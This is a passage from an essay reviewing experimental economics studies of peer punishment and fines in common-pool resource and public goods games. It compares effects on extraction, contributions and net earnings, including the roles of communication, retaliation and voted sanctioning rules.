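The experimenters used 25 tokens in all the sessions with fines because agreements had broken down most often with that number. Players could see how much each of the others had put in, identified only by a computer number. After ten rounds, new instructions let them pay a fee at the end of each round to fine another player. The fee was between 5 and 20 cents and the fine between 10 and 80 cents, depending on the session. Players could not discuss any of this. Players who were fined received a written note that gave the total but not who had fined them.

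Players bought more fines when the fee was low and when the fine was large compared with the fee. They mostly fined those who had put the most tokens into the resource. A few fines went to players who had put in less than others, apparently from people who had just paid a fine and suspected these players of imposing it. Ostrom calls this form of counter-punishment "blind revenge". Because players could only guess who had fined them, they fined people who had not broken any standard the group might have held.

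Whether fines alone helped depends on the baseline. Groups that could fine ended with 9 percent of the maximum after costs, better than the baseline of −3 percent but worse than the baseline of 21 percent. The 21 percent baseline is more appropriate because it allows for the improvement that groups made with practice anyway. Compared with that baseline, fines raised the gross surplus by 16 percentage points but cost 28. In the game's currency, a group gained about 52 cents a round from lower extraction, while fining cost it about 91 cents.

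Even the gross gain may not be entirely due to the fines. The groups that could fine also saw each player's individual choice, while groups in the ordinary baseline saw only the total. Players might take less when others can see their choices, or more when they see a heavy user prosper. To separate the effect of fines from that of information, one would have to compare fining groups with groups that had the same information but no fines, in the same late rounds.

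### Talk followed by fines

The result was very different when groups talked once before the fines began. They earned 85 percent of the maximum before subtracting the cost of the fines and 67 percent after (69 percent in the 1998 summary). Groups that talked once but had no fines earned 55 percent, so the fines now more than paid for themselves, adding 30 percentage points and costing 18.

The most likely reason is that the players had agreed in conversation on how much each should take. A player who saw someone put in 9 tokens could then tell whether that was a broken promise or an honest difference of opinion, and so could the player who was fined. The players also preferred to fine an offender and carry on rather than abandon restraint for good after one violation.

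One talk plus fines was no better than talking before every round, though. Groups that kept talking earned between 62 and 73 percent without fines. Fines helped most where players could make an agreement once but not revisit it.

In the last treatment, players who had already played baseline and fining sessions returned to hold what Ostrom calls a constitutional convention. They could discuss a joint strategy, vote on whether to have fines, and set the amounts. Four of the six groups adopted an agreement, with fines between 10 cents and $1. They earned 93 percent of the maximum before fines and fees and 90 percent after, and players broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time. The fines and fees came to about 10 cents a round for the whole group. The two groups that adopted no agreement earned 56 percent, and their players took too much 42 percent of the time.

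These results are the best in the series, but they also require the most caution. The four groups chose fines themselves, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Counting all six groups that had the opportunity, whether or not they chose fines, avoids this problem. Their average after costs is about 79 percent, still above the 67 percent for groups on which the experimenters imposed fines. But six groups are very few, and the players were more experienced than those in the other treatments. The groups without an agreement did about as well as groups in the one-talk treatment, which suggests that they were not unusually uncooperative and that the fines themselves made some of the difference.

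### Later tests in groups of four

Two studies from 2015 tested fines in smaller groups whose members could not communicate. Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan ran the first, *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment*. Kingsley repeated it with a modified design in *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments*.

In Cason and Gangadharan's version, each player had 12 tokens a round for 10 rounds. The group optimum was 5 tokens each in the resource, and the Nash equilibrium was 8. A player could pay 1 token to fine another player 3 tokens, up to five times per target in each round. Kingsley reports that players put an average of 7.29 tokens in the resource without fines and 6.80 with them, across 12 groups in each condition. Groups that stayed at those levels every round would earn 79 and 87 percent of the maximum,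 respectively, before costs. The difference was too small to raise earnings once players had paid for the fines. Cason and Gangadharan also ran a linear public goods game, where punishment worked faster and more strongly.

Kingsley's players had 50 units each and played for 15 rounds, with a group optimum of 25 units and a Nash equilibrium of 40. A fine again cost the buyer 1 and took 3 from the target, but players could buy as many as they wanted. There were eight groups in each condition. Average extraction fell from 33.2 units without fines to 29.5 with them. The drop was statistically significant and closed nearly half the gap to the optimum.

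Earnings per person rose from $20.54 to $21.08 before fees and fines, but fell to $17.25 after them. Each player gained an average of 54 cents from lower extraction and lost $3.83 in fees and fines, about seven times as much.

Kingsley also ran a public goods version with the same payoffs at the optimum and at the Nash equilibrium. Fines had almost exactly the same effect on cooperation, and earnings fell there too, from $20.64 to $19.01. So the poor result in the commons game does not seem to come from players taking instead of giving. Both versions had a curved payoff.

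### Why curved payoffs make punishment harder to aim

In a linear public goods game, such as the ones Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used in their punishment experiments, the group earns the most when every player contributes everything they have. Anyone who gives less is free riding, and each unit withheld lowers the group's earnings by the same amount, so players can identify free riders without calculating anything.

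With a curved payoff, the best extraction level is somewhere in the middle, and players may disagree about where. Taking less than the group optimum wastes some of the resource's value, so the most restrained player is not always the most helpful. In Kingsley's game, players received more punishment when their choices were more selfish than the group average, but also when they were more generous, at a bit under a third of the rate. Some of the punishment of generous players could have been a response to groups taking too little. When Kingsley left out the rounds in which this was possible, the effect was the same size, but the evidence for it was weaker.

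A second difficulty is that the curve is nearly flat at the top, so taking slightly too much does the group very little harm. The person who does so still gains, and a fine has to cancel that gain. The next table shows these effects for Kingsley's commons game, assuming that the other three players take 25 units each. Each sanction costs the group 4 units in fee and fine.

| Units taken by the fourth player | That player's gain | Loss to the group | Sanctions needed to cancel the gain | Cost of those sanctions to the group | Rounds of restraint needed to repay it |
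|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 8 | 32 | 6 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 11 | 44 | 3 |

Punishing someone who takes 50 units pays off within three rounds if it works the first time. Punishing someone who takes 30 would take 20 rounds to pay off, but the game lasted only 15. A group that wanted to maximize its earnings would therefore fine only large excesses. But players who fine everyone who takes more than the average will fine smaller and smaller excesses as cooperation improves, because the average falls.

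The groups also had little to gain from more restraint. A group whose members each take a steady 33.2 units already earns 89 percent of the maximum in this game, so perfect restraint would have added little more than a dollar per person over 15 rounds. Four players at the Nash equilibrium still earn 64 percent of the maximum, compared with 39.5 percent for the eight players at Indiana. Fines are more likely to recover their cost where overuse does more damage, so these small groups were a hard test in that respect.

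### Fines with an announced limit

An earlier experiment by Marco Casari and Charles Plott, *Decentralized Management of Common Property Resources* (2003), avoided several of these problems. They took their rules from charters that villages in the Italian Alps had used for centuries to manage shared forests and pastures. Any player could pay a fee to inspect another. If the inspected player had taken more than a publicly known limit, they paid the inspector a fine that rose with the excess. Groups used the resource considerably more efficiently under this system than without it.

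This system differed from the Indiana fines in who could be fined and who received the money. The limit made it clear to everyone how much was too much. Players who stayed within it could not be fined, so nobody could use the system for blind revenge against them. Because the inspector kept the fine, the group lost only the inspection fee. An inspector who guessed correctly could also make a profit, which removed most of the reason to leave the job to others.

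For the same reasons, the experiment provides less evidence about whether people will punish at their own expense. A selfish player has good reason to inspect a suspected heavy user if the fine is large enough. The experimenters also set the limit, whereas a real group would first have to agree on one, as the villages that wrote the charters did.

### Whether fines add anything to talk

Cason and Gangadharan (2016) revisited the Indiana researchers' question in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, again with curved payoffs. They tested fines and nonbinding talk separately and together. Talk worked significantly better than fines, which did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not the players could also talk.

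The first half of that result fits the earlier studies fairly well. At Indiana and in both 2015 experiments, fines without communication lowered extraction somewhat but did not raise net earnings. Finding no effect on extraction is more pessimistic, but the effect in Cason and Gangadharan's own earlier commons game was only half a token.

The second half conflicts with the Indiana finding that fines added 12 percentage points, after costs, to what a single conversation achieved. Both could be true if fines are useful mainly when talk leaves a lot of room for improvement. In Indiana's 10-token game, repeated talk brought groups to nearly 100 percent, so fines could only have cost them money. In the 25-token game, one player could do much more damage, and a quarter of decisions broke the agreement after a single talk, so fines had room to help. Testing this explanation would require varying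 the temptation, the amount of talk and the fines together, which none of these studies did.

### Small groups and short games

Most of these comparisons use between three and twelve groups per condition. Players within a group react to one another, so the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Kingsley calculated that a commons experiment with eight groups per condition would have only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Cason and Gangadharan found in 2015. A null result from a study of that size is weak evidence that fines don't work.

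The length of the games may bias the results against punishment. Kingsley found that players received less punishment as the rounds went on, as one would expect if early fines taught people to hold back. Punishment might therefore have looked better in a longer game, but at the rate players gained from lower extraction, they would have needed about 90 more rounds of the same restraint, with no further fines, to recover what they had lost by round 15. Kingsley notes that punishment does work better over longer periods in linear public goods games, at least when people can't punish back.

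The players were university students who stood to gain or lose a few dollars, and they had equal endowments and exact information about the payoffs. In the games with fines, they also saw for free what everyone had taken. A fisher usually has to spend time or fuel to get that information, and often gets it wrong. The fixed yield curve also leaves out one benefit of restraint, a larger stock in later rounds.

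## Laboratory experiments in which the stock regrows

Restraint is worth more when the stock regrows than it was in the Indiana games, so fines could in principle save more, but on their own they have saved very little. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), which reports the best-known experiment of this kind, found that fines without communication did not raise the harvest, even before subtracting what the fines cost. Elinor Ostrom co-wrote the paper, and its result was less favorable to punishment than her earlier one at Indiana.

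### Five people harvesting at once

Each group of five shared a 29-by-29 grid on their computer screens. Players moved with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, which filled a quarter of its cells. Each period lasted four minutes, and everyone harvested at the same time, so a player who hesitated could lose a token to someone else.

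New tokens grew only next to existing ones. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014), a later study on the same grid, reports that each second an empty cell has a 1 percent chance of growing a token if all eight of its neighbors hold one, and a proportionally lower chance if fewer do. When tokens are spread evenly, growth is roughly logistic, as in the fishery example. The grid gains about 1.6 tokens a second at the start and a maximum of about 2.1 when it is half full.

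The best plan is therefore to wait until the grid is half full (nearly two minutes, by the same arithmetic), then take only the new growth, and clear the grid just before time runs out. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues estimate that this would yield about 665 tokens. A group that takes everything immediately gets little more than the original 210.

Waiting is hard to sustain, though, because at the starting density a token left in place for a minute adds only about a third of a token to the stock. Any of the four other people may also take both the original token and the new growth.

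In some periods, players could pay one token to fine another player two tokens, at any moment while tokens remained on the grid. In some, they could type messages to one another before harvesting began. The experiment had 165 people in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. Three of these allowed neither messages nor fines, and the other three allowed messages, fines or both. There were six treatments of five or six groups each. Half the treatments began with the three periods without messages or fines, and half ended with them.

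### What talk and fines did to the harvest

Groups that began without talk or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, leaving nothing to harvest for the rest of the period. They emptied it faster in the second and third periods.

A regression on all 198 periods estimates that talk added 92 tokens to harvests and fines added 4, though the effect of fines was not statistically significant. It also estimates that, as groups repeated the same condition, harvests rose by 17 tokens each period in groups that could only talk and fell by about 10 in groups that could neither talk nor fine. Adding up the estimates gives the following harvests, before fees and fines.

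| Condition | First period (tokens) | Third period (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 289 | 269 |
| Fines only | 289 | 263 |
| Talk only | 407 | 442 |
| Talk and fines | 411 | 420 |
| No talk or fines, after three periods of talk | 410 | 391 |
| No talk or fines, after three periods of fines | 257 | 238 |
| No talk or fines, after three periods of both | 361 | 342 |

Fines made essentially no difference, with or without talk, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 22 tokens, so the data are compatible with the group losing 40 tokens a period because of fines or gaining nearly 50. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues also report that earnings fell significantly when groups gained the power to fine after three periods with neither fines nor talk. Harvests were already falling from period to period without fines, so this is weak evidence that fines reduced earnings.

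The fines failed here because they had no visible effect on how anyone harvested, whereas at Indiana they lowered extraction but cost more than they saved. Groups that could not talk averaged 3.09 fines per period, which destroyed only about 9 tokens, or 3 percent of the harvest. In half of the periods that allowed fines, nobody used them.

### Why a fine needs a message

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues think that players who were fined without any words could not tell what they had done wrong. In the Indiana experiments, a player made only one choice per round, so the likely reason for a fine was fairly obvious. On the grid, a player could annoy the others by starting too early, moving too fast, taking too many tokens, or stripping a cluster that would have regrown.

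The best evidence for this account is that people who were fined then harvested more slowly in groups that could talk, but went on harvesting like everyone else in groups that could not.

Players who punished without talking mostly fined people who harvested too fast or had too many tokens. A target might have worked out the reason by comparing totals, but still would not have known how slowly to harvest, because the group had never agreed on a pace. Groups that could talk often agreed not to harvest at all for a set length of time. Anyone who harvested before then was clearly breaking the agreement, and players in these groups gave that as their main reason for punishing.

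Another possible explanation is that the fines were too small. When five people clear about 280 tokens in 90 seconds, each person collects about 0.6 tokens a second, so a player could earn back a two-token fine in just over three seconds. Larger fines might well have worked better among players who couldn't talk. But size can't be the whole explanation, because players who could talk slowed down after fines of the same size.

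It is less clear whether fines helped once people could talk. Players also scolded free riders in the chat, and groups that could only talk harvested about as much as groups that could talk and fine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fines fail when players can't talk, but much weaker evidence that talking makes fines worth paying for. At Indiana, adding fines to a single conversation did help. Players on the grid could talk before every period, so fines may have had less to add.

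The same pattern appears in contribution games, where people give instead of take. Across the 360 experimental conditions of *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), communication was the best predictor of whether punishment helped.

### Fear of retaliation and damaged agreements

Fear of retaliation may also have made the fines less effective. In a survey afterward, players who could not talk named this fear as an important reason for not punishing, while players who could talk did not mention it. Actual retaliation was uncommon. Players who were fined punished back 13 percent of the time when they could not talk and 9 percent of the time when they could. Experiments on counter-punishment in contribution games also found little punishment and little cooperation.

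At a rate of 13 percent, retaliation cost a punisher about a quarter of a token on average, on top of the one-token fee. That makes the fear of retaliation look exaggerated, although the rate might have been higher if the most worried players had punished too. Fear can help explain why there were so few fines, but not why people who received one ignored it. It also did not stop groups that could not talk from imposing more fines than groups that could (3.09 per period against 2.03).

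The other possible explanation is that fines damage agreements. Groups that had been able to talk kept most of their gains after the experimenters stopped letting them talk, but groups that had been able to both talk and fine did not. Harvests in this second set of groups fell if members had used the fines and held up if they had not. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues infer that punishing one another weakens a cooperative agreement.

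Other explanations are possible. Groups with unreliable members would have had more reason to fine and would also have been more likely to stop cooperating later. An agreement that depends on the threat of fines should weaken when the threat is removed, even without resentment. The contrast with talk alone is less certain than it seemed in 2010. In a later study by Janssen, Tyson and Lee, earnings fell significantly when 21 new or recent groups, none of which could fine, lost the ability to talk. The earlier study had only five such groups, which may have been too few to detect a decline.

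Damaged agreements also can't explain why fines failed in groups that never talked, since those groups had no agreements. Fining did seem to have a lasting effect on them. After three periods with fines only, groups harvested about 32 tokens fewer per period than the regression would otherwise predict. That estimate is barely significant and rests mostly on six groups, so the finding needed repeating.

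### Learning from failed enforcement

*Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that closely followed the 2010 experiment and then tested whether groups could learn from the experience. In it, 288 students at an American university played in 72 groups of four. Each group played nine four-minute rounds on a slightly smaller grid, which started with 169 tokens and could yield about 548. As in the 2010 experiment, a player could pay one token to take two from someone else.

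The groups started in one of three ways, each meant to imitate a failure of regulation:

- With no enforcement, players could neither talk nor fine for the first three rounds.
- With lax enforcement, they could do both from the start. The researchers expected that groups with no experience of overuse would see no reason to fine anyone.
- With abusive enforcement, they could fine but not talk. The researchers did not impose any abuse themselves; they expected that fines without discussion would turn spiteful.

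Groups that had started with no enforcement or abusive enforcement then had three rounds with both talk and fines. Afterward, all groups lost both.

Half the groups also received guidance on restorative justice whenever they could talk. In this approach, the people involved in rule-breaking explain themselves, repair the harm and adjust the rules if necessary. These groups were asked to discuss whether, how and why to use fines. If anyone imposed one, the punisher and the target were to have an equal chance to explain. Players were also asked to listen, stay civil and try to settle any disputes. The other groups had the same time to chat and the same prompt to think about managing the tokens.

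In the first three rounds, when groups could not talk, the 25 groups that could fine did no better than the 25 that could not. Median harvests after costs were 209 and 212 tokens in the two sets of groups that could fine, and 204 and 215 in the two that could not. Talk then raised harvests in all four sets. The next table gives median harvests per round, after fees and fines, while the groups could talk and in the three rounds right after.

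| How the group started | Guidance | With talk and fines (tokens) | Afterward, with neither (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax enforcement | No | 346 | 351 |
| Lax enforcement | Yes | 374 | 392 |
| No enforcement | No | 362 | 390 |
| No enforcement | Yes | 395 | 402 |
| Abusive enforcement | No | 352 | 354 |
| Abusive enforcement | Yes | 421 | 422 |

Guided groups did better from every starting point, and guidance helped most after abusive enforcement. Unguided groups that had a bad experience with fines harvested about as much as other unguided groups, and nearly half of them never decided whether to use fines.

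DeCaro and colleagues used the chat logs to score each group's understanding of fines, from not knowing what they were for to seeing how to use them efficiently. Most groups noticed only that fines cost money and might provoke revenge. Guided groups that had started with abusive enforcement began at that level too, but over three rounds many seem to have worked out that several people could punish an offender together. This makes the fine larger and spreads the cost, and one player pointed out that it is harder to retaliate against three people than against one. That reasoning is close to Boyd and colleagues' model of coordinated punishment, and it directly addresses the fear that players reported in 2010.

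Seven of the 12 guided groups that had started with abusive enforcement agreed to use fines, four of them in this coordinated way. Only one of the 13 unguided groups with the same start did so. Across the whole experiment, groups that agreed to punish together had the highest harvests in the last round with talk, a median of about 429 tokens. But groups chose their own rules, so the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to agree on punishment.

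These results also count against the idea that fines generally erode agreements. Guided groups with an abusive start harvested as much after losing talk and fines as before, although most of them had agreed to use fines. Fines may do less damage when the people fined helped decide what the fines would be for. But three rounds is a short test. Groups that had started with lax enforcement played six rounds without talk or fines, and their median harvests slipped in the last three, to 321 tokens without guidance and 331 with it.

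It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from restorative justice in particular. The instructions told players to discuss fines, a topic the other groups were free to ignore, and any prompt to talk about enforcing agreements might have helped. Guidance also helped groups that had a lax start, and six of those 11 guided groups decided not to use fines at all. The conclusion that groups learn more from abusive enforcement than from none depends on comparing 12 guided groups with 14, using one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. I would want a replication before deliberately giving any group a bad start, but two experiments with the same kind of resource have now found that fines fail without talk.

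### Scarce words and uncertain stocks

Real resource users often have little time to talk and cannot see everything the others do. Janssen, Tyson and Lee tested both limits on the original grid in 44 groups, without fines. Some groups could chat for four minutes before harvesting, while others could chat only during the harvest, when typing a message meant giving up tokens. In some groups, each player could see only six cells in any direction.

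When chat was costly, groups sent about 10 messages per period instead of about 50. Their harvests still rose once they could talk, but significantly less than with free chat. One group, however, raised its average harvest from 325 tokens to 524 with just 14 short messages over three periods, most of them pleas to share or wait and promises to do so. Limiting what players could see had no significant effect on its own. Players could not fine each other, so the study does not show whether a limited view makes punishment less accurate.

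Players may also be able to make fines more informative. A small first fine can serve as a warning, and a larger one later shows that the others have noticed a pattern. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compared such graduated fines with strict ones. The graduated fines worked better in the long term, according to *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning*, a summary on collective-action.info. Support for letting groups choose their own sanctions was only partial.

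Uncertainty about the stock also makes the dilemma harder, because people may disagree about how much is safe to take, but it doesn't always make them reckless. *Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems* (Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy, 2015) describes an experiment by Schill and colleagues in which heavy extraction could push the resource into a less productive state. Groups became more cautious when this shift was more likely. Being able to talk at any time may have mattered, because in an irrigation experiment where people couldn't talk, higher risk made little difference to what they did.

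More precise warnings may not help much either. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups that knew only that a collapse threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that also knew the range in which it lay. The growth rate has a clearer effect. Laboratory tests in *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* found that groups managed the resource well only when ecological conditions were favorable and enough members were willing to follow a rule even when doing so left them worse off.

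Uncertainty about other people may matter less than uncertainty about the resource, at least in very small groups. Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, had 83 pairs play a common-pool game over many rounds, and only uncertainty about the environment predicted how much people took. Pairs are a special case, however, because a player who knows the total taken can always work out how much their partner took. In a group of five, the total alone doesn't show how much each of the other four players took.

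## Evidence borrowed from public goods games

Much of the optimism about peer punishment comes from public goods games, in which the temptation is to give too little. Experimenters have studied these games far more than extraction games. They have tested what happens when players punish cooperators or retaliate against their punishers, and whether people will choose to live under sanctions. Some of the results don't carry over to a fishery or a pool of credits, where the temptation is to take too much.

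### The linear payoff

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a typical version of the game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into the fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to every player, whoever contributed it. If a player contributes g tokens and the whole group contributes G, that player earns:

20 − g + 0.4 × G

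Whatever the other players do, giving a token leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 tokens better off, so a selfish player gives nothing.

If all four players give all 20 of their tokens, each earns 32, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 20. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three give theirs, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Compared with full contribution, the free rider gains 12 tokens and the group's total earnings fall by 12.

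If players can pay 1 token to deduct 3 from someone else, four such fines cancel the free rider's gain and cost the group 16 tokens in total. If the free rider then contributes fully, the group earns that back within two rounds.

### Contributions with and without punishment

Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000) reports the experiment that made punishment a major topic in economics. In the main sessions, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups of four stayed together, while others got new members every round. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent, and each additional point a player assigned to the same person cost more. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

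| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5 percent of players gave everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it.

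Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others, and punished them more the further they fell short. The targets seem to have understood why. In fixed groups, players who were punished for giving less than all their tokens raised their contributions in the next round 89 percent of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In the grid experiment by Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, by contrast, people who were fined without any discussion went on harvesting as before.

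Punishment took longer to raise net earnings. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment earned more than those without it from the fourth round, and reshuffled groups did so from the ninth. By the last round, the advantage was about 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in reshuffled ones. Higher contributions alone would have raised earnings by about 41 percent in fixed groups and 30 percent in reshuffled ones, so fees and fines still used up at least half of the gain after ten rounds.

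Punishing in reshuffled groups is hard to explain by self-interest, because the punisher is unlikely to meet the target again. Fehr and Gächter removed even that small chance in a second experiment, published in 2002, in which no two players met twice. Sigmund (2007) describes the design as six rounds without punishment followed by six with it. Contributions fell without punishment and rose with it, even though only other players would benefit if a punished free rider began to contribute more. Sigmund puts contributions under punishment at almost 100 percent, whether or not groups stay together. This matches the fixed groups in the earlier experiment, but its reshuffled groups finished at about 62 percent.

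Anger is the most likely motive for punishment. In a separate questionnaire, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people how they would feel if they met a group member who had given 2 tokens when the others had given 14 to 18. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance. When the others had given only 3 to 7 tokens, the median fell to 4.

### Fifty rounds instead of ten

Punishment cost the most at the start, so its effect on net earnings should improve in a longer game. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. They suspected that punishment had looked wasteful in earlier work because the games were too short, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on the study. Punishment lowered net earnings in the 10-round games but raised them substantially in the 50-round games. Bryner, in *Threat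 of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, writes that earnings rose because players contributed more and, once they knew that others would punish, rarely had to be punished.

Good behavior lasted until the final rounds, when some players tried free riding and others punished with impunity, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. Gächter argued that real relationships seldom have such a definite end. That is reasonable for neighbors who share a forest, but less so for users who know when their access will expire.

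A more serious limitation is that players in the 50-round games could not find out who had punished them and retaliate, a restriction Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out. When the two researchers ran long games that allowed this, group earnings did not rise over time relative to groups without punishment.

### Punishing cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same ten-round games with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using the payoffs described above. In the games with punishment, a player could pay a fee of 1 token to fine another player 3 tokens. Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. The last column of the table shows the gain in earnings before fees and fines, calculated as the change in contributions multiplied by 0.6.

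| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Gross gain per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 5.5 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

Each fine costs a four-player group 4 tokens, or 1 per player. A typical group in Boston could impose about five fines a round before punishment lowered its earnings, while one in Samara could impose only about one. In Muscat and Athens, any fine was a net loss. Punishment raised contributions by a statistically detectable amount in 11 of the 16 cities.

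People punished free riders about equally hard in every city. The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who had given at least as much as the punisher. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Free riders in those cities had less reason to give more, since they might be punished anyway. Most earlier research had used students in the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment was generally rare, so its results had looked more universal than they were.

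Revenge explains part of the pattern. Players who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, even though they could only guess who had punished them. Some may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad. However, the measure of antisocial punishment is somewhat broad, since it includes cases where a player who gives nothing punishes another who gives nothing, perhaps in the hope that both will do better.

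Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students are too few to show which features of a society matter, but the correlation is evidence against expecting peer punishment to make up for weak formal enforcement.

### Punishing the punishers

In most of these experiments, players never learn who punished them, so they can't retaliate. In a 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players saw who had punished them and could punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have with no punishment.

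That rate is roughly twice what Janssen, Holahan and colleagues observed among harvesters who could not talk. It need not be very high to do damage, because the punisher alone suffers the retaliation while the whole group benefits from the punishment. In the linear game, a fine that makes a free rider give 5 more tokens in the next round earns the punisher 2 tokens that round, for a fee of 1. If the free rider responds with a single 3-token fine, the punisher is left with a net loss of 2 tokens. A selfish player would then punish only if the free rider was likely to keep giving more for several rounds, and an angry player might hesitate.

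### Choosing to live under sanctions

In the experiments so far, researchers imposed a punishment system on the players. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) instead let 84 people choose, at the start of each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and a group without. About a third chose sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had moved to the sanctioning group and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

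People may have moved because they saw how much better the sanctioning group was doing, so this is encouraging evidence about learning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sanctions, because the first to join may have been the most willing to cooperate and punish. Members of that group could also reward one another. Moving also protected them from free riders in the other group, whose behavior no longer affected their earnings. Fishers who form a sanctioning group on an open lake don't have this protection, because people outside the group still take fish from the same stock.

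### Voting on who may be punished

Groups that can't get away from their free riders may still be able to restrict how members punish. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote on such restrictions. They had noticed that in their own and others' experiments, about a fifth or more of all punishment fell on people who had given more than average. Such punishment made the most generous player in a group give less in the next round.

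In the experiment, 160 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Half the groups tried unrestricted punishment first and then voted three times. The other half voted five times, starting before they had any experience. On each ballot, players voted separately on whether to allow punishment of members who gave less than the average, exactly the average, and more than the average. A player who fined someone paid a quarter of what the target lost.

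In 160 group votes, no group ever allowed the punishment of above-average contributors, though this is slightly less striking because a tie counted as a no. Some individuals did vote to allow it, and low contributors were more likely than others to do so. Most groups eventually allowed the punishment of below-average contributors, but a minority never allowed any punishment.

Groups that allowed only the punishment of low contributors contributed the most and had the highest net earnings. Groups on which the experimenters imposed unrestricted punishment contributed more than groups where all punishment was banned, but had lower net earnings. Punishment therefore raised net earnings only when it was restricted to low contributors. As with the Indiana groups that chose their own fines, the groups that adopted this restriction may have been more cooperative than those that didn't. But the restriction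 also has a direct effect, because it prevents blind revenge against generous players and removes their fear of it.

### Paying for punishment in advance

A group that votes on whom to punish may still have to decide who pays for the punishment. One solution is a punishment fund that players pay into before they know whether anyone will break the rules, much as residents pay taxes to support a police force. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, compared such a fund with peer punishment among 238 students in Vienna, who played 50 rounds in 18 communities of 12 to 14 people.

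Each round, players chose among a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a punishment fund, and staying out. In all three games, a player could give 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the other players in that game. With peer punishment, a contributor could pay half a unit to fine a free rider 1 unit. With the fund, players paid half a unit in advance, and each payment added 1 unit to the fine for every offender. In both games, only players who had failed to contribute could be fined, so antisocial punishment was impossible.

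When everyone cooperates, each player earns 2 units under peer punishment, because nobody has to punish, but only 1.5 units under the fund. A selfish player would rather cooperate and let others pay into the fund, unless the fund also fines people who don't pay. In nine communities the fund fined only those who gave nothing to the other players, while in the remaining nine it also fined those who gave but did not support the fund.

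Peer punishment was the most popular choice in the first round in every community, but it slowly became less popular. The fund came to dominate in six of the nine communities where it fined nonpayers and in none of the nine where it did not. People also contributed to the shared benefit far more often in the communities with the stricter fund.

The difference arises because players can see who hasn't paid into a fund, even when there is nobody to punish. With peer punishment, once everyone contributes, nobody can tell a punisher from someone who would leave the punishing to others, so players cannot punish these second-order free riders. Under the stricter fund, a player who stops both contributing to the public good and paying into the fund saves 1.5 units but loses 1 unit for each remaining payer, so the arrangement holds as long as at least two others keep paying. The fund in this experiment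 was also incorruptible and never fined the wrong person, which is a generous assumption about real enforcers.

### How much the design matters

These studies changed one or two rules at a time, so they can't show which rules matter most. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* varies 14 features at once, including group size, game length, the cost of punishment, and whether players could chat. It had 7,100 online participants and compared pairs of games that were identical except that one allowed punishment. The first wave tested many designs once each, and the second tested 20 new pairs with 8 to 12 groups in each condition.

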